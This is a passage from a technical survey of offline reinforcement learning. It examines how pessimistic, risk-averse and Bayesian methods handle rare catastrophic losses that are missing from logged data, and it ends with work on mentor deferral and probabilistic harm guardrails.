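V* − V^π = [V* − max Q] + [max Q − V^π]

Here V* is the value of the best policy and V^π is the value of the current one. Pessimism keeps the second bracket small but can make the first one large. When CQL's policy switches to the new treatment, the highest estimate is 4, so the first bracket is 6 and the second is 0. With a floor of 7, the first bracket is at most 3.

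The table gives average scores over 11 tasks with robots in mazes, in a kitchen and handling objects:

| Method | Before online learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 |
| CQL, then online learning without pessimism | 42 | 29 |

On a task with a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Dropping the pessimism at deployment was worse than keeping it (last row). Cal-QL helped most with narrow data. With varied data, CQL's values were usually above the floor already, and the two methods behaved alike.

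Cal-QL's floor depends on the recorded returns, which can be misleading. Because the trading desk's log contains no crashes, Cal-QL would stop lowering its value estimate for selling crash insurance while the trade still looked profitable.

Cal-QL also fixes one level of pessimism before deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents evidence that the best level depends on the online task. The most pessimistic of four policies did best when that task matched the one in the logged data, but the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the task's physics and rewards.

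Their method, HiP3, therefore postpones the choice. It trains a pool of policies in a learned simulator, each with a different balance between high predicted return and low uncertainty. It then ranks them with trial runs on the live task and keeps the best few. At every step, a selection algorithm picks one of these according to the current state, and only that policy learns from the result. After 100,000 online steps, the average scores over 12 running-robot datasets were:

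| Method | Same task as the log | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO, trained online from scratch | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |

MBPO was trained without the log, but on average it outperformed Cal-QL even on the original task. Pessimism may not explain the whole gap, because MBPO also trains in a learned simulator and Cal-QL does not. When the logs included expert behaviour, Cal-QL clearly outperformed MBPO on the original task.

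HiP3's performance still dips when online learning begins. Its trials also run optimistic policies on the live task before anyone knows how they will behave. Ranking the policies by estimated value instead of running trials lowered the average score on four of the changed tasks only slightly, from 82.1 to 78.4.

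## Rare losses in well-sampled actions

The drawbacks of pessimism would be easier to accept if it also prevented rare disasters. We can test this by adding an action C (unrelated to drug C) to the choice between A and the thousand B actions. C gives a reward of exactly 1.2 nearly every time, but about once in 20,000 uses, at random, it loses 40,000. Its true mean is 1.2 × 0.99995 − 40,000/20,000, or about −0.8. A, with a mean of 1, is still the best action, and C is worse than any B.

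The log contains 10,000 trials of C, as many as of A. The chance that none of them has a loss is 0.99995 to the power 10,000, or 61 per cent, and C's average is then 1.2. A single loss would lower the average to −2.8, and any sensible method would reject C. Over many logs the estimates average to the true value of −0.8, but no single log gives an estimate near it. The calculations below assume a log with no losses.

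### Confidence bounds

A and C have the same number of trials, so the margin that Xiao and colleagues use is 0.045 for both. C's lower bound is 1.16 and A's is 0.96, so the pessimistic rule picks C, which is worth −0.8 per use. The rule would have done better with no margin, because the highest raw estimate almost always belongs to a B action, which is worth 0.

The guarantee behind this margin doesn't cover C, because it assumes 1-subgaussian rewards and C's true standard deviation is 283. The 10,000 observed rewards are identical, so nobody could discover this from them.

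Someone who knows how large a loss can be might use a bound that allows for it. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of possible rewards. For a range of width R and k actions, the margin is

R√(ln(k/δ)/(2n))

If rewards lie between −40,000 and 10, the margin is 890 for both actions, and C stays 0.2 ahead. (A's normally distributed rewards could exceed 10, but practically never do.) This bound is valid but nearly useless, since it would take about 8 billion trials of A to raise its lower bound above 0.

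Hoeffding's margin is the same for steady and erratic actions, although a steady action's mean takes fewer trials to estimate. Bennett's inequality corrects this by using the true variance V:

√(2V ln(k/δ)/n) + R ln(k/δ)/(3n)

This bound would separate the two actions, because V is 80,000 for C and 1 for A. Unfortunately, as Maurer and Pontil point out, nobody can observe V. Their *empirical Bernstein bound* replaces it with the sample variance V_n, which comes from the log:

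√(2V_n ln(2k/δ)/n) + 7R ln(2k/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The second term is larger than before because the sample variance may be lower than the true variance. For a single action whose record shows no variation, Maurer and Pontil's results still allow a true standard deviation of up to R√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)), which is 979 here at 95 per cent confidence.

| Lower bound on a loss-free log | A | C |
|---|---|---|
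| Based on the number of trials | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| Hoeffding, with the full range | −889.41 | −889.21 |
| Empirical Bernstein, with the full range | −98.00 | −97.76 |
| Bennett, with the true variance | −12.26 | −24.60 |

C's sample variance is 0, so the first term of the empirical Bernstein margin vanishes for C but not for A, and C's lead grows from 0.20 to 0.25. Only Bennett's bound puts A first, and it uses the true variance, which the log does not contain. Estimating the variance makes the second term more than seven times as large here and, worse, changes which action comes first, although the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) says that estimating it loosens the bound relatively little.

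Maurer and Pontil then propose *sample variance penalization*, which, for rewards, means choosing the option with the highest average minus a multiple of √(V_n/n). If one of the best options has no variance, the method's excess loss shrinks as 1/n, while the excess loss from choosing by the average alone can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. They also consider the objection that a high-variance option's average is as likely to be too low as too high. C is a worse case for the method than such an option, because C's sample variance is low in exactly those logs where its average is too high.

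### Ensembles, behaviour constraints and CQL

Ensembles do no better, because their members all learn the same estimate for an action whose recorded rewards are identical. If ten members each learn from a random resample of the rows, the lowest estimate is about 0.98 for A and 1.2 for C.

Behaviour constraints allow C because it appears often in the log. With four trials of each B, the log has 24,000 rows, and A and C each account for 42 per cent of them. BCQL therefore permits both, and C has the higher average.

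CQL is no safer. With the chi-squared penalty described earlier and α = 0.1, its policy takes action C about 70 per cent of the time and action A about 29 per cent. Its true average reward is about −0.28, compared with 0.08 for a policy that copies the log.

### The rule of three

Surgeons face a similar problem when they report a series of operations without a serious complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out that such a series does not show that the complication never happens, and recommended a formula now known as the *rule of three*. Under this rule, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n, for n above 30. An event with probability p fails to occur in n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because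 ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For C, the limit is 3 in 10,000, six times the true rate. If we know that a loss would be 40,000, C's mean could be as low as 1.2 − 12 = −10.8. C is better than A only if losses occur less than once in 200,000 uses, and confirming that with the same confidence would take 600,000 trials without a loss. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) likewise argues that ordinary random sampling can't provide the guarantees needed when testing highly reliable systems. It adds that reinforcement learning methods with cost constraints mostly address frequent costs.

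However, A has also had 10,000 trials without a loss of 40,000. By the same rule, its mean could be as low as −11, so C is still ahead by 0.2. Doubt about unseen losses applies equally to both actions unless something besides the data, such as the terms of a contract, distinguishes them. If A's terms rule out losses above 10, its range shrinks to 20 and its Hoeffding margin falls from 890 to 0.45. A's lower bound is then 0.55 while C's is still −889, so the pessimistic rule picks A.

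A Bayesian can put such knowledge into a prior, and here the choice of prior matters a great deal. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compare three priors that statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance about a probability. After 10,000 trials without a loss, these priors lead to very different estimates for C:

| Prior for the probability of a loss | Estimated probability | Estimated value of C |
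|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 10,002 | −2.8 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 20,002 | −0.8 |
| Limiting case, Beta(0, 0) | 0 | 1.2 |

The Jeffreys prior gives the right answer only by coincidence, and any of the three would lower A's estimate as much as C's if we used it for both. Winkler and colleagues conclude that priors of this kind are not really uninformative when an event has never occurred, and recommend using what one knows. In their example, doctors gave a new contrast agent for X-rays to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a risk of up to 1.8 per cent. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the upper limit to 0.11 per cent. If we had knowledge about C equivalent to one loss in 20,000 earlier uses, we would estimate the probability of a loss at 1 in 30,000 and C's value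 at −0.13, which is low enough to reject it.

They also warn against treating the upper limit as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gives a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder, while their own prior gives 5.3 per cent, so the "conservative" rate made the illness look less likely. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official drug-safety guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, and that this can make some of them look more common than they are.

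### Methods for heavy-tailed rewards

Rewards are *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are more common than under an exponential distribution. C's rewards are not strictly heavy-tailed, because its losses never exceed 40,000, but methods for heavy-tailed rewards would still seem a natural remedy.

*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the *median of means*. This method splits the log into K blocks, estimates the value from each block and takes the median of the K estimates. The error bound at confidence 1 − δ grows as √(1/δ) for a simple average with finite variance, but only as √(ln(1/δ)) for the median of means. At δ = 0.001, ignoring constants, these factors are about 32 and 2.6. A pessimistic version replaces the median with a lower quantile, which also handles thin data.

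To test this, Zhu and colleagues added heavy-tailed noise to the recorded rewards. On several D4RL datasets, their methods scored about 1.3 to 3 times as much as the unmodified algorithm, and the pessimistic version was nearly always better than the plain median. But the noise was symmetric with a mean of zero, so extreme values carried no information about which action was best, and a method could ignore them without doing worse. This doesn't hold for C, where the extreme value is the only reason to avoid the action.

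Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the average of rewards z₁, …, z_n with

(1/λ) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(λzᵢ)]

where λ is negative. They assume positive rewards and treat abnormally large ones as noise, which the formula almost ignores. In a test on ten draws from a heavy-tailed distribution with a mean of 1, the mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 1.54 for the simple average, in exchange for some bias. The formula reacts in the opposite way to large losses, which dominate the sum.

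The next table applies these estimators to C, using 30 blocks and λ = −0.1.

| Estimate of C's value | No loss in the log | One loss in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| Median of 30 block averages | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Lowest of 30 block averages | 1.2 | −119 |
| Log-sum-exponential | 1.2 | −39,908 |

The median of means is the worst choice here. Even if the log contains the loss, it affects only one block, which the median discards. This doesn't contradict the method's guarantee, which allows an error proportional to 283/√10,000, or 2.8, while the actual error is 2.0. A recorded loss strongly affects the last two estimators, but none of the four can account for a loss that is not in the log.

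### Losses that the recorded behaviour avoided

Sometimes a log contains no disasters because the people or programs that produced it avoided them. Pessimism works well in this case because a policy that stays within the data also avoids the disasters.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained five offline algorithms on D4RL and on robot-arm tasks after replacing the recorded rewards with wrong ones: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. The table shows normalized scores on Hopper for ATAC, an algorithm with a theoretical guarantee of pessimism.

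| Hopper dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Mixed | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On the medium dataset, ATAC did slightly better with wrong rewards than with the true ones. The robot in the dataset stayed upright for 457 steps on average, and the policies trained on wrong rewards stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed.

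A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the log contains no data from after a fall. A pessimistic algorithm can therefore stay within the data for 1,000 steps most reliably by not falling. Li and colleagues call this incentive a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the labelled reward, whether or not the labels are correct, subject to staying within the data. Imitation does not ensure staying within the data, because copying a recorded action can still lead to a state from which the log has no recorded continuation.

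The result holds only for data in which staying within the log goes together with doing well on the true reward, a property Li and colleagues call *positive data bias*. In Hopper's medium dataset, longer episodes have higher returns, so the bias is strong. The mixed dataset contains many different ways to stay upright, some of them poor, and ATAC scored 24 to 53 points lower with the wrong rewards. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate which behaviour is better, and in most cases the policies trained on the wrong rewards at best matched the recorded behaviour or imitation.

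Li and colleagues chose the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward by running trial policies and comparing their true scores, so the true reward influenced the results. For Hopper and Walker2d, they also deleted the rows in which the robot falls before training on wrong rewards, so that a policy couldn't stay within the data by falling. With the true reward, this deletion alone raised ATAC's score on the random dataset from 5.6 to 18.8, but it hurt CQL badly. On Walker2d's medium dataset, CQL scored only 2 with the true reward once the falls were deleted, so the wrong rewards may not be the cause of its scores of 1 to 15 when trained on them.

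Li and colleagues then tested deletion as a safety method on 16 datasets in which simulated robots incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They removed every row with a cost and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets. The best specialized safety algorithm for each dataset, trained on the full data, did so on seven. On the four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit.

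Deleting falls from the dataset works because a falling robot passes through postures that an upright robot does not. Without those rows, the data no longer covers those postures, so a pessimistic policy avoids them. C's loss, however, comes from the same state and action as its ordinary gains. Deleting it leaves thousands of rows with a reward of 1.2 and no gap in the data that would make a pessimistic policy avoid C.

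Like a behaviour constraint, the survival instinct can make a policy keep repeating a bad action that is common in the data. Li and colleagues warn that new reward labels cannot easily correct such a bias. Even if the trading desk's data were relabelled to give selling crash insurance its true value of −4 a day, a sufficiently pessimistic policy would go on selling it.

### Three reasons for a missing loss

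A loss can be missing from a log through avoidance, luck or deletion.

| Reason | Example | Rows for the dangerous action | Effect of pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | No physician operated on a stable patient | Few or none | Keeps the policy away |
| Luck | 10,000 trials of C happened to contain no loss | Many, all good | Accepts the action |
| Deletion | Traders who suffered the loss closed, and their records disappeared | Many, all good | Accepts the action, unless the deletion leaves a gap as it did for Hopper |

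The number of rows is usually enough to tell whether an action was avoided, but not whether an absence of losses is due to luck or to deleted records. More data reduces the error from luck but can increase the error from deletion. Suppose 100 desks each use C 10,000 times, and every desk that suffers a loss goes out of business and its records are lost. About 61 desks survive, with 610,000 trials and no losses. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 1 in 203,000 on the probability of a loss, which is a tenth of the true rate. C's mean appears to be at least 1.003, so even a careful analyst who knew that A was safe and worth exactly 1 would choose C over A.

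When a medical study finds no cases of a side effect, researchers have to ask why. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the study looked for harm, how many patients it followed and for how long. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* notes that when a study does not mention a side effect, it is often unclear whether nobody had it or nobody reported it. That analysis therefore counted only studies that reported on the side effect. The equivalent for C would be to count only desks whose records would have survived a loss.

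## Optimising for bad outcomes instead of the average

The methods described so far rank actions by their average return, lowered where data are scarce. A *risk-averse* learner ranks them by how well they do in bad cases. Some methods use the worst outcomes of each action, and others use the worst of several plausible models of the environment.

### Conditional value at risk

The usual measure of bad outcomes is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average outcome within the worst given fraction of cases. Suppose ten episodes had returns of −20, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Their average is 3.6. The CVaR at 20 per cent is the average of the two lowest returns, −9, and at 10 per cent it is −20. In general, for the worst fraction q,

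CVaR = (1/q) ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to q

where F⁻¹(τ) is the τ-*quantile*, the return that a fraction τ of episodes fall below.

A Q-function stores only an average, so it can't supply these quantiles. A *quantile critic* is a network that takes a state, an action and a level τ, and estimates the τ-quantile of the return. Its training target is r + γZ(s′,a′,τ′), where Z is the critic's own estimate for the next step and τ′ is a random level. The loss multiplies each error by τ when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.1, an estimate one unit too high adds nine times as much to the loss as one that is one unit too low, so the estimate settles where about a tenth of the targets lie below it. (IQL applies the same lopsided weights to squared errors.) Averaging the critic's estimates at random levels between 0 and q gives the CVaR.

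### Risk aversion with a behaviour constraint

In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) combined a quantile critic with BCQ to make O-RAAC. BCQ's generative model still proposes the actions, but the network that adjusts them is trained to raise the CVaR instead of the average return.

They first tested the risk-averse part alone, on a simulated car that learned by trial and error. The car loses 10 points at every step and gains 370 at the goal. Each step above the speed limit has a 20 per cent chance of a 25-point penalty.

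| Policy | Average return | CVaR at 10% | Steps to goal | Steps above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes CVaR | 48.0 | 48.0 | 33 | 0 |
| Maximizes the average | 79.8 | 15.6 | 24 | 13 |

An earlier risk-averse method, which assumed normally distributed returns, underestimated their spread and drove as fast as the risk-neutral one.

The offline tests used D4RL's running robots. A robot that ran too fast or leaned too far had a 10 per cent chance at each step of a penalty between 30 and 70. The table gives the CVaR at 10 per cent:

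| Dataset | O-RAAC | BEAR | BCQ with a quantile critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 214 | 15 | 66 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 595 | 44 | 556 |
| Walker2d, medium | 751 | 517 | 31 |
| Walker2d, expert | 1,172 | 1,017 | 773 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,416 | 1,252 | 1,008 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 | 852 | 606 |

O-RAAC also had the highest average return of the three on the expert datasets. Without the generative model, its CVaR fell to −55 on HalfCheetah's medium data and 71 on Hopper's. Risk aversion alone did not correct extrapolation error, because a critic can be as wrong about the quantiles of an unfamiliar action's return as about the average.

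These penalties are too common to represent the rare losses that matter to the trading desk. A car that spends 13 steps above the limit is penalised at least once in about 95 per cent of episodes. If a robot's log had a million steps and half were in the risky range, it would contain about 50,000 penalties. The tests show that a learner can avoid losses that occur many times in its data.

### Lowering every quantile

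*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) introduced CODAC, which extends CQL by applying its push-down and push-up terms to the quantiles at every level. In the version the paper analyses, the penalty lowers all of an action's quantiles by the same amount, which depends on the density ratio. For example, a penalty of 4 would change quantiles of −10, 5 and 8 to −14, 1 and 4. The distribution moves down but keeps its shape, so an action that looks steady in the log still looks steady after the penalty.

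Ma and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough penalty, the estimated quantiles are very likely no higher than the true ones at any level. The same then holds for the CVaR at any fraction. Like CQL's theorems, this one assumes that the recorded behaviour gives every action some probability. It also assumes that the probability density of returns is at least some ζ > 0 throughout their range. The penalty must cover a sampling error of

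(1/ζ) √(5|S| ln(4|S||A|/δ)/n)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the log contains the action in that state.

Action C nearly always returns 1.2 but loses 40,000 about once in 20,000 uses. It violates the density assumption because it never gives a return between those two values. Even if a thin spread of outcomes filled the gap, ζ could be at most about 1/40,000. With 10,000 trials and δ = 0.05, the sampling error would then be about 3,000 for both C and A.

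In the experiments, a simulated point had to reach a goal, and a region on the way imposed a large penalty with small probability. The logged data came from an agent that ignored risk.

| Method | Average return | CVaR at 10% | Steps in the risky region, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, maximizing CVaR | −6.1 | −14.7 | 0 |
| CODAC, maximizing the average | −8.6 | −52.0 | 108 |
| CQL | −7.5 | −43.4 | 93 |
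| O-RAAC | −10.7 | −64.1 | 139 |

O-RAAC did badly here because it stays close to the recorded behaviour, which was careless. When a four-legged robot replaced the point, CODAC again had the best CVaR but still spent 348 steps in the region. Ma and colleagues suggest that CQL's average was poor because averages are sensitive to outliers, which may be missing from the training data. CODAC would have the same difficulty if the log contained no penalties from the region.

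Training CODAC to maximize the CVaR did not always improve it. On two of the six datasets for O-RAAC's running-robot tasks, the version that maximized the average had the higher CVaR. Ma and colleagues suspect that noisy CVaR estimates made training unstable. Penalizing every quantile also did not help in the scheduling problems of *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), where only the average mattered. Even the best setting did slightly worse than penalizing the average alone.

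### One penalty for ignorance and chance

O-RAAC and CODAC each add risk aversion to a separate remedy for thin data. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use risk aversion for both purposes. Their method, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of simulators on the log, as MOPO and MOReL do, but makes the simulated experience unlucky:

1. For a simulated state and action, draw several possible next states from the ensemble.
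2. Rank them by estimated value.
3. Continue from one of the worst. With ten candidates and a fraction of 20 per cent, this is one of the lowest two.
4. Train the policy on this experience together with the recorded rows.

The candidates vary widely if the outcome is random or the simulators disagree. Suppose the value of the next state is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ_A from chance and σ_E from disagreement. CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes is then 1.755√(σ_A² + σ_E²) below the mean. With σ_A = 4 and σ_E = 3, the reduction is 8.8, and it would be the same if the two numbers were swapped.

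Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on exchanging currency before a deadline and on choosing HIV drug doses. Scores run roughly from 0 to 100.

| | 1R2R | CODAC | O-RAAC | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency, CVaR at 10% | 64.0 | 67.6 | 0.0 | 27.0 |
| Currency, average | 78.8 | 74.0 | 0.0 | 100.4 |
| HIV, CVaR at 10% | 53.9 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 35.8 |
| HIV, average | 73.5 | 59.9 | 6.6 | 70.5 |

In the currency task, caution reduced the average return by about a fifth. Without the unlucky sampling, 1R2R's CVaR on that task fell to 31.4. In the HIV task, RAMBO, a pessimistic simulator method that maximizes the average, had a CVaR of 52.5, so risk aversion may explain little of 1R2R's success.

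In tests on simulated robots pushed by random forces, 1R2R was best or close to best when it learned from varied data collected during an agent's training. It did much worse on some datasets that included expert behaviour. On one of these, from Walker2d with strong pushes, it scored 10.8 and TD3+BC scored 60.2. All the methods were tuned by running their policies in the true environment.

### Bad steps and bad episodes

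1R2R simulates bad luck at every step, which can be far more pessimistic than considering the worst episodes. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of losing 10. Both losses occur in 1 per cent of episodes and exactly one occurs in 18 per cent, so the CVaR of the whole episode at 10 per cent is −11. Applying the CVaR step by step gives −20, as if both losses were certain.

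O-RAAC and CODAC have a related problem, because in each state they consider the worst tenth of the returns still to come, even if the episode has gone so well that none of those returns would make it one of the worst episodes overall. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) corrects this by adding the rewards collected so far and the current discount to the state. After a good start, the policy then mainly avoids losses large enough to cancel its gains. In a simulated trading task, the paper's variant of TD3+BC had about the same CVaR as CODAC but a higher average return. It outperformed both CODAC and O-RAAC when the log came from random trading.

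*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2025) keeps the policy near the data in a different way. O-RAAC's shift can move an action away from the recorded ones, for example into the gap between two common actions. RAMAC's policy is a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into an action step by step. It is trained to imitate the log and raise the CVaR at the same time. On medium-expert data for three running robots, about 1 per cent of its actions were unlike any recorded in similar states, compared with 6 to 29 per cent for O-RAAC. It also had the highest CVaR of seven methods on all six datasets tested.

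These comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. On Hopper's mixed data, CODAC's CVaR was 1,449.6 in Ma and colleagues' tests and −160.1 in Fukazawa and colleagues', although both used versions of the same penalized task. Fukazawa and colleagues ran only 50 test episodes for each method and dataset, so each CVaR at 10 per cent depends on about five of them.

### The test on A and C

A's rewards are normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1, so its CVaR at 5 per cent is 1 − 2.06 = −1.06. For C, losses make up a thousandth of the worst 5 per cent of cases, which gives 0.001 × (−40,000) + 0.999 × 1.2, or about −39. Anyone who knew these figures would choose A. The learner has only the log:

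| | A | C, truth | C, no loss in 10,000 trials | C, one loss in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| CVaR at 5% | −1.06 | −38.8 | 1.2 | −78.8 |

If the log contains no loss, the risk-averse learner still picks C, and C's lead grows from 0.2 on the average to 2.26 on the CVaR because CVaR penalises A's ordinary variation. If the log contains a loss, the average is already enough to reject C. CVaR therefore never improves the choice between these two actions. It helps with actions like speeding in the car example, which have a good average and losses that the learner has seen.

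Using a smaller fraction would not help. With n trials and a fraction q, the estimate of CVaR depends on about the n × q worst trials. For C's 10,000 trials, that is 500 trials at 5 per cent and one at 0.01 per cent. If the log contains no losses, that one trial also had a reward of 1.2.

Small samples distort CVaR more than they distort the average. Each B action has only four trials, so its estimated CVaR at 5 per cent is its worst trial. The true figure is −2.06, but more than half of the thousand B actions look better than A. Confidence margins can correct this, and *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends lower confidence bounds to a broad class of risk measures for one-step decisions. But a margin based on the number of trials still would not separate A from C.

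The way a critic represents returns can also hide the loss. Suppose a critic stores 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest at 0.5 per cent. C's 0.5 per cent quantile is 1.2, so this critic would value C at 1.2 even with unlimited data. It would need about 10,000 quantiles for the lowest to reflect the loss.

### Extrapolating from milder losses

Some events, such as floods and market falls, come in all sizes, and the moderate ones provide evidence about the extreme ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use *extreme value theory*, which fits a standard curve to all losses above a threshold and extends it beyond the largest one observed.

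For example, suppose 500 of 10,000 losses exceed 100, by 50 on average, and become exponentially rarer with size. The theory then estimates the average of the worst 0.1 per cent of losses as

100 + 50 × [1 + ln(0.05/0.001)] = 346

This estimate uses 500 losses, while averaging the worst 0.1 per cent directly would use only ten. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained neural networks to hedge financial risk with this method. The networks behaved much like ones trained on plain CVaR under ordinary conditions but lost less in extreme scenarios.

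There is no such warning in C's record, because it contains no moderate losses for the method to fit a curve to. When no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the method falls back on plain CVaR, which is 1.2 for C.

### The worst plausible world

Since the log contains no trace of C's loss, a learner can take the loss into account only if it considers possibilities that the log doesn't show. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that does this. It considers a large set of *world-models*, each a complete theory of which observations and rewards follow from any sequence of actions. It also has a *mentor*, a person or a trusted policy that can act in its place. At every step, the agent does the following:

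1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β, such as 95 per cent.
3. For each possible policy, it finds the lowest expected return that any of these models predicts, and picks the policy for which this figure is highest.
4. It decides whether to defer. It draws a world-model and a theory of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well such a mentor would do in such a world. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

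Consider three theories about C, all of which agree that A is safe and worth 1:

| Theory | Prior probability | Chance of 10,000 trials without a loss | Probability after those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| C never loses | 80% | 100% | 92.95% |
| C loses once in 20,000 uses | 10% | 61% | 7.05% |
| C loses once in 1,000 uses | 10% | 0.0045% | 0.0005% |

With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first two theories. C's worst-case value is then −0.8, so the agent prefers A. (Cohen and Hutter assume rewards between 0 and 1, but rescaling them would not change the choice.) The unseen loss affects this choice because 10,000 trials are too few to refute the second theory. With β = 0.9, the agent keeps only the first theory and picks C.

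As with the confidence bounds, this works only because something besides the data distinguishes C from A, in this case the prior. If A were as doubtful as C under the theories, the agent would be more likely to defer to the mentor, who may know something that isn't in the log about the actions.

### Events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. It says that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will very probably never be the one to make E happen first. Nobody has to describe E to the agent. The probability that this holds for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

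1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model μ. The constant c_E is the prior probability of another model, μ_E, divided by w(μ).

The proof depends on a model, μ_E, that makes the same predictions as the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. No data collected before E can therefore make μ_E less probable relative to the truth. While μ_E is among the models the agent considers, any action that brings about E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else, or defers if every option is worth zero.

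The required β can be very close to 1. If w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E = 0.1, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999. At β = 0.99, the formula gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which would raise the probability of the true model.

The theorem gives only limited protection against C. It defines an event by the history up to and including an action, so it covers the agent's own choices, such as using C for the first time. After 10,000 uses, choosing C is no longer unprecedented, and whether a loss follows is a matter of chance. The agent avoids C only if, as in the example, a theory in which C is a bad choice remains probable enough.

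Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite this pessimism, the agent's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its probability of deferring falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent will take the better one more than half the time, whatever β is. With a β close to 1, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, but it may take some of the mentor's actions much more often than the mentor does. A quantilizer, which samples from the best-rated share of trusted actions, would limit that increase.

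These results require the agent's set of theories to include the true world and the mentor's policy. The set must also include μ_E, which restricts E to events that a program can recognize within set limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter allow the set to contain every computable world-model, which makes these assumptions mild but the calculation infeasible. The performance guarantees hold only in the long run, with no figure for how long that is. The theorem restricts only the agent, so the mentor may still cause the disaster. An offline learner has only a log, so it cannot ask a mentor for help.

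### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a *guardrail*, a separate check that blocks an action if its probability of harm could be too high. It compares the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the right expert sees. The committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the right expert's, but it may come from an expert whose theory the data have nearly ruled out.

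They therefore rank the theories by current probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction c of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If c is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is at most the highest estimate among the kept theories at every step, even if the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

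In the example, the true theory had a prior probability of 10 per cent, so for δ = 0.05 the fraction c must be below 0.005. With c = 0.004, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and gives the correct chance of a loss from C, 1 in 20,000. Averaging over all three theories would give about 1 in 280,000. The guardrail treats harm as binary, so someone still has to decide that 1 in 20,000 is too high when the loss is 40,000.

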